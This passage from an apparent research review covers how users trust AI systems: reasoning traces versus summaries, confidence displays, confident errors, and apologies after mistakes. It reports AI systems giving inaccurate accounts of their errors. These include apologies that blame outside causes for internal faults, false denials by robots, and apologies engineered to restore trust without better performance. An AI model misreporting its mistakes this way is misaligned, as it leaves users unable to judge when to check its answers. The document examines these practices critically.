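| What the user sees | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
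|---|---|---|---|
| A trace with a stumble | 24 | 12 | 67% |
| A trace without a stumble | 56 | 8 | 88% |
| A summary that never mentions stumbles | 80 | 20 | 80% |

Someone who has used these traces for a while will have learned that smooth reasoning usually leads to a right answer. If the company switches to summaries, all the displayed reasoning will look smooth, and this user may trust the system more, expecting 88% of the answers to be right when the true figure is still 80%. With enough feedback, the user's expectation should fall back to 80%, but the user will still be unable to use smoothness to tell the safer answers from the riskier ones.

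Palod and colleagues' example of an integral shows what a summary can leave out. In the trace, R1 uses a rule about symmetrical functions, writes "But wait", checks whether the rule always holds, and proves that it does. The summary states the rule but omits both the doubt and the proof that resolves it. The instructions for the summaries were to give the "key events and outcomes" concisely and clearly, and didn't mention uncertainty.

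Summarising can also make a mistake harder to notice. If a trace contradicts itself and the summary drops one of the conflicting claims, the reader sees only a missing step. In the moral reasoning experiment by Park and colleagues, people missed the error and still relied heavily on the system in 27.5% of cases with a missing step, compared with 14.5% of cases with a contradiction.

Summaries also hide how long a trace was. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined traces from problems at the limit of what models could do. The typical trace had about 2,100 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) when the answer was right, about 2,700 when it was wrong, and about 6,400 when the model never reached an answer. The length of a full trace therefore gives users at least a rough sign that the model is struggling, but summaries limited to 250 words all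 look much the same.

Text that contains no reasoning can make a system seem more reliable. Before giving advice, one version of the chatbot in *Watching AI Think* displayed a short statement that it intended to give expert, evidence-based guidance. People described this version as trustworthy and competent, although the researchers used the same instructions to generate the advice in every version. A summary that mainly describes how careful the model has been could have the same effect.

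### Whether people can use the raw text

The main argument for tidying traces is that most people can't use the raw version, so they lose little when it is removed. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) measured by experiment which earlier steps in a trace influenced later ones, then asked people to identify them. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In *When the Chain Breaks*, users described long traces as repetitive and badly organised, and several lost track of how premises led to conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* counts backtracking as a burden on readers for a similar reason.

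Readers may also react to errors that don't affect the answer. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps in a trace depend on each other, models do not use most of their errors to derive the final answer. In a sample of these unused errors that the researchers checked by hand, the model had switched to another approach in 40% of cases and corrected the mistake in 33%. The €56 in the coat example is an error of this kind. A reader who rejected every answer with such an error in its trace would reject many good answers, and a summary that left these errors out would prevent that.

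This argument is serious because people sometimes give weak signs too much weight, as they did with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment. If readers treat mistakes or hesitation in a trace the same way, removing them could improve decisions even though it also removes some information.

Readers can still benefit from a trace without understanding how it works. Levy and colleagues tested whether people could tell which step influenced which, but a reader doesn't need to know that to notice a model repeating itself. One user in *When the Chain Breaks* looked for errors where the reasoning repeated itself. This is sensible, since repeated calculation was the best sign of a wrong answer in Lee and colleagues' analysis of competition mathematics. The school-leavers who could not solve a problem were also better at judging its answer with R1's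 full trace than with nothing.

Companies can also show something between a raw trace and a summary that hides every doubt. *ReTrace* uses two visual layouts that divide a trace into phases, such as the first solution and later checks, with a short summary of each phase and the original text one or two clicks away. This made the model's hesitation easier to see. When people estimated how much of the reasoning consisted of checking, their typical error was 14.6 percentage points with the raw text and 0.3 with either layout, both of which displayed the proportions. Some were surprised by how long the model had spent re-examining its work, and 17 of the 18 participants preferred one of the layouts to the raw trace.

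A simpler option would be a summary that leaves out the doubts the model resolved and keeps the ones it did not. For the integral, it would give the symmetry rule and its proof in a line or two. For the coat, it would include the model's unresolved doubt about whether the delivery charge depended on the discounted price. It would also include the comparison between €57.60 and the €60 limit, so the customer could see the mistake. None of these experiments included such a summary.

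## Trust after warnings, repeated errors and apologies

A doubt that remains in a summary of the AI's reasoning may also affect how the user reacts if the answer turns out to be wrong. Most experiments on hedges and reasoning traces end before users learn of an error, so they can't show how people treat the next answer, or whether a warning beforehand or an apology afterwards makes a difference.

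### Errors that came with a warning

An error should reduce trust less if the system had expressed doubt about that answer. Suppose a system's "I'm sure" answers are right either 95% or 70% of the time, and the user considers both rates equally likely. Its "I'm not sure" answers are right 60% of the time in either case. If an "I'm sure" answer is wrong, the probability of the 70% rate rises from 50% to 30 ÷ (30 + 5), or 86%. A wrong "I'm not sure" answer leaves that probability at 50%.

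An error seems to damage a human witness's credibility more when the witness was confident about it. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), by Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, reports two experiments with this result. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes one case, about a car accident. People at first found the confident witness more credible than the unconfident one. After learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident witness more credible.

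In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people treat a witness's confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they learn how well the two match, and that credibility then depends on whether the witness had good grounds for the belief. By this logic, a system that confidently quotes the wrong price because the shop's website was out of date should lose less trust than one that misread the page, provided the user learns the reason.

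Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, studied how stated uncertainty and apologies affect trust when an artificial teammate makes a mistake. They conclude that suitable communication helps limit the loss of trust after a failure, but some effects appeared only among civilians. A warning that helps preserve trust in one group of users may therefore have little effect in another.

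### Five confident errors in a row

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people play a betting game with 60 questions. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. For each question, participants saw a simulated AI system's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, then learned the truth and won or lost the money.

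In the control group, about 70% of the answers were right. The displayed percentages were a good guide to which ones, ranging from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. Someone who accepted every answer at 45% or above and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of them correctly. The control group judged 89% correctly, so people learned to use the display almost as well as possible.

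Another group saw ten questions of this kind, then five wrong answers with confidence of 70% or more, then 45 ordinary questions. Its bets averaged 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group, and it judged 78% of answers correctly. Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Answers judged correctly after question 40 |
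|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

The drop in bets after a single confident error could be due to chance. Three errors clearly lowered bets and five lowered them further, but more than five made little additional difference.

People who had seen five confident errors eventually judged the answers nearly as well as the control group, but they kept betting less. From question 19 onwards, they won $1.58 on average, compared with $2.07 for the control group. Much of that difference came from their smaller bets.

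Their lasting caution may have been justified, however. By question 40, someone in this group who had followed the percentages throughout would have been right about 80% of the time, compared with 91% in the control group. After 25 ordinary questions since the errors, participants had some reason to think the fault had passed, but nobody had told them what it was or whether it might return.

The bets measure how sure participants were of their own verdicts, which is narrower than trust in the system. Participants could win 10 cents by betting that an answer was wrong, so a small bet meant that they doubted their verdict, which they had based on the displayed confidence. The errors reduced trust in the displayed percentages as much as trust in the answers.

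The experiment has a more serious problem as a test of warnings, because the groups differed in how many errors they saw as well as in whether a warning came with them. During the five altered questions, the control group would have seen one or two wrong answers on average, all with modest confidence, while the other group saw five with high confidence. To separate the two effects, another group would need to see five errors in a row with low confidence.

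A third group saw five right answers with confidence of only 10% to 40%. Its bets also fell below those of the control group, though by less than after confident errors. Since this group had seen no errors in those five questions, the misleading percentages must have lowered its bets. A company therefore can't protect trust simply by attaching a warning to every answer. Users who keep finding that the doubtful answers were right will stop taking the warnings seriously or waste effort on them.

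Confident errors in one subject also reduced trust in the other, though by less. When the errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on questions in that subject and by 0.5 cents in the other. The drop in the other subject could be an overreaction, or a sensible inference that a system with misleading percentages in one subject may have them in another.

Dhuliawala and colleagues observed the slow recovery within a session of about seven minutes, and they suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken the effect. A short betting task is also a poor substitute for weeks of work that affects someone's income. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study of trust among gig drivers who used an AI decision aid in their work, points out that most studies of trust under uncertainty have used hypothetical or low-stakes scenarios.

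### An overall score instead of individual results

People can trust a system less for its confident errors only if they know which answers were wrong. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), 1,224 people predicted whether participants in a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. A machine learning model gave them a prediction and a confidence score. The scores were always between 50% and 80% for half of the groups and between 80% and 100% for the other half.

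After making 20 predictions, participants learned that the model had got either 55% or 95% of them right. They then made 20 more, and every group saw the same model predictions for these. The model's stated confidence still affected how likely people thought each prediction was to be right, by 0.56 standard deviations, but it had no reliable effect on how often they followed the model or how much they said they trusted it. Higher earlier accuracy, by contrast, raised trust ratings by 0.77 standard deviations and people's willingness to switch to the model's prediction by 0.75.

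Some participants had therefore used a model that gave every prediction a confidence score of at least 80% but was right little more than half the time. The analysis found no sign that they trusted it less than an equally inaccurate model with lower confidence scores. This differs from the results with witnesses and with the betting game, probably because participants learned only that the model had made nine mistakes in 20 predictions. They couldn't tell whether it had been more confident in its right predictions than in its wrong ones.

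The experiment also compared models that were generally confident with models that were generally less confident. It wasn't designed to test whether people follow a model more on its confident predictions than on its doubtful ones, which is the main purpose of a hedge. Its result is still relevant to anyone who chooses an AI system by its score on a published test, because the score measures how often the system is wrong but not whether its wrong answers come with a warning.

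### Apologies people like and apologies that change what they do

After an answer proves wrong, the system can apologize. Unlike the self-corrections in Sen and Lee's health conversations, an apology need not include the right answer. It can express regret, explain the error, accept responsibility, promise improvement or combine several of these.

In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people compared rote, empathic and explanatory chatbot apologies for factual errors, invented content and biased answers. They generally preferred the explanatory ones. The experiment did not measure whether they would rely on the chatbot's next answer, and someone can like an explanation because it is polite and informative but still look elsewhere next time.

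In an experiment summarised by TU Dortmund, a German university, 261 people saw a simulated failure by a conversational AI system, followed by either a human-like attempt to repair trust or one based on an explanation. Both restored trust ratings to a similar degree, but people who got an explanation were significantly more likely to keep using the system. The higher usage doesn't show that the explanation helped them decide when to use it.

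OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, describes two experiments that measured reliance directly. People estimated either a weight or an attractiveness score with advice from an AI system or a human expert. After some accurate advice came a large error and then one of four responses:

- no apology
- a simple apology
- an apology that blamed the adviser's own limitations
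- an apology that blamed something outside it

The measure of reliance was the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their own estimate towards the adviser's. Someone who first guesses 60 kg, hears 80 kg and settles on 70 kg has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5.

This measure fell by 0.45 after the AI system erred and apologised, compared with 0.34 for the human expert. A simple apology from the AI system did not significantly restore either reliance or confidence in its advice. Adding a cause for the error to the apology restored some reliance when people estimated weights, but not when they scored attractiveness, and it had no significant effect on confidence in either task. Where giving a cause helped, an external cause worked better than an internal one.

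The internal and external causes were more alike than their labels suggest. According to the summary, the internal version mentioned image features that the tool did not yet support, while the external version mentioned a lack of similar images in the information fed into the AI. In both cases, a user who sees another such image has the same reason to expect a mistake. If the external version makes people rely more on the system for these images, it increases their reliance where they should be careful.

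According to the summary, it might sometimes be acceptable for an apology to blame outside factors for an internal fault, for example to keep the user of a navigation aid calm. A calm driver may well be safer in the short term, but the false explanation leaves the driver unprepared if the same fault sends the car the wrong way again.

Other studies disagree about whether an agent should blame itself. In an investment game with 40 choices, *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* (2021) found that a machine-like agent restored trust better by blaming something external, and a human-like agent by blaming itself. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* found that agents seemed more intelligent, likeable and effective at recovering when they accepted the blame and apologised sincerely than when they blamed others, but it had only 37 participants and measured only their impressions. The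 two results may be compatible if the agents in the second study came across as fairly human. The best-received explanation did not have to be true in any of these cases.

### Regret and explanation after bad advice

Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021) studied regret and explanation separately in *Trust repair in human-agent teams*. Their 66 participants, mostly students, played a game in which they had to return to base with little ammunition while a virtual robot warned them about enemies. The robot's first advice was right. It then told them to move forward because there were no enemies, but an enemy appeared.

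The robot afterwards told all participants that its advice had been wrong. Some also heard an apology ("I am really sorry"), some an explanation, some both and some neither. The explanation was that the robot had misclassified the enemy because they carried an ally's weapon. The robot then gave a third piece of advice, and participants rated their trust before finding out whether it was correct.

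Average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.06 to 4.01 after the error and rose to 4.44 after the message. The rise was clearest when the message included both regret and an explanation. With regret alone, the rise was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. With only an explanation, or with neither, it could easily be due to chance.

That is weaker support for a full apology than it looks, because the groups already differed before the apology. People who were about to receive both an expression of regret and an explanation had lost more trust after the error than those about to receive only one of them. They had more trust to regain, and unusually low ratings tend to move back towards the average anyway. The group that heard neither ended with higher trust than the group that heard both.

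The messages also had no detectable effect on whether people expected to follow the robot's advice. Average willingness fell from 5.85 for the first piece of advice to 4.43 for the third. The exact size of the fall is uncertain, because the paper describes a six-point scale but gives an average of 6.09 for the second piece. An apology may therefore have made people feel better about the robot without making them more willing to follow its advice.

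In interviews afterwards, some participants said the explanation had reassured them. Others became suspicious because it suggested that the robot was working at the edge of its abilities. Their suspicion seems reasonable, since an enemy with an ally's weapon could appear again and nothing in the message suggested that the robot would now recognise one. Kox and colleagues count this as a failure to repair trust, but participants could equally have been learning about a real limitation. In Dzindolet and colleagues' soldier experiments, by contrast, explanations raised trust in the aid even when that trust was unwarranted.

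### The same mistake three times

*Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) counted three studies for apologies from robots and three against. An apology after one error gives the user little chance to see whether anything changes, but most users of an unreliable system will see several errors, and possibly several apologies.

In *Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. The study had 240 participants and the robot made three mistakes, according to *Robot* (2023), an article about the study from the University of Michigan School of Information. None of the four responses fully restored the robot's overall trustworthiness, and denials did worst. Apologies, explanations and promises restored people's belief that the robot meant well,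 but not their belief in its ability or integrity.

For ability, this is roughly what should happen. An apology can be evidence of good intentions, at least from a person, but not that a robot can now do the job. In their research review *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern, with apologies helping likeability recover more than perceived intelligence. The Michigan article presents the incomplete recovery as a problem that calls for better repair strategies. It also reports the researchers' advice that a robot should master a new task before trying to repair trust, which would make the recovery more deserved.

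Another experiment shows that trust can recover for reasons unrelated to reliability. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, asked 400 people to check boxes that a virtual robot picked in a warehouse. For most groups, the robot picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth of ten attempts. After each mistake it apologised, denied the error, promised to do better or said nothing, depending on the group. A control group saw no mistakes.

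Before the task, participants rated how strongly they believed the robot could have feelings and other conscious experiences. Those who believed this more strongly responded better to its apologies. Each extra point on that scale was associated with a change in trust that was 0.44 points more favourable after an apology, compared with 0.15 after silence. The figure was 0.32 for denials, although the difference from silence could be due to chance, and the figure for promises was about zero.

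The robot was equally unreliable in all of these groups. Whether a participant thought it could feel regret did not affect whether it would pick the right box next time, and its denials were false. Esterwood and Robert suggest that designers could make apologies work better by encouraging people to see robots as capable of experience. They also warn that this may be deceptive, and that if a robot repairs trust effectively but can't perform any better, people will trust it when they should not.

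In the warehouse, participants could compare the number on each box with the one on a monitor, so they could still notice the next mistake even if they had regained trust without good reason. Someone who asks a language model about a medicine or a contract often has no such check. An apology could then do more to restore reliance, because the person would notice fewer of the later errors.

### When renewed trust is deserved

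A recovery in trust is deserved if the new level of trust suits how the system now performs. Suppose an AI assistant reads invoices and reports the total due, and gets 10 in every 100 wrong. A user rates their trust at 6 out of 7 and checks 10 in every 100 invoices, chosen at random. After one expensive mistake, the rating falls to 4 and the user checks half of the invoices. The assistant then displays, "I'm very sorry. I misread that total and will take more care." The rating returns to 6 and the user goes back to checking 10 in every 100, although the assistant still makes errors at the same rate.

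Now suppose that 20 of the 100 invoices have a second column of figures, and that 8 of the 10 errors occur on those. An accurate explanation would tell the user to check these 20 and accept the rest. If a check costs €2 of the user's time and each missed error costs €40, the results for 100 invoices are:

| Stage | Trust rating | Invoices checked | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
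| Before the mistake | 6 | 10 | 9 | €380 |
| After the mistake | 4 | 50 | 5 | €300 |
| After the apology | 6 | 10 | 9 | €380 |
| After an accurate explanation instead | 5 | 20, all with a second column | 2 | €120 |

The apology fully restores the user's trust rating, while the explanation restores only part of it. But after the apology, the user still cannot tell right totals from wrong ones. After the explanation, the user accepts 87% of the right totals without checking and only 20% of the wrong ones, so the gap between the two rates rises from 0 to 67 percentage points.

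A full recovery of trust can be justified even if the error rate stays the same. If a missed error cost only €10, then at a 10% error rate, leaving an invoice unchecked would cost €1 on average, less than the €2 check. The user would have been right to check few invoices at the start, and the apology would have corrected an overreaction to one bad result. Whether a repair helps therefore depends on how much errors cost and how far trust had fallen below what the system deserved, and a trust rating taken after the apology measures neither.

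A human-like manner may make users more likely to regain trust that the system hasn't earned. Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Normality* that minor errors seem more normal when a conversational agent appears human, so users are less likely to look for the cause or react badly. Two experiments generally supported this. That would be harmless for a typing error, but a user who dismisses a wrong invoice total as an ordinary slip may never notice the second column.
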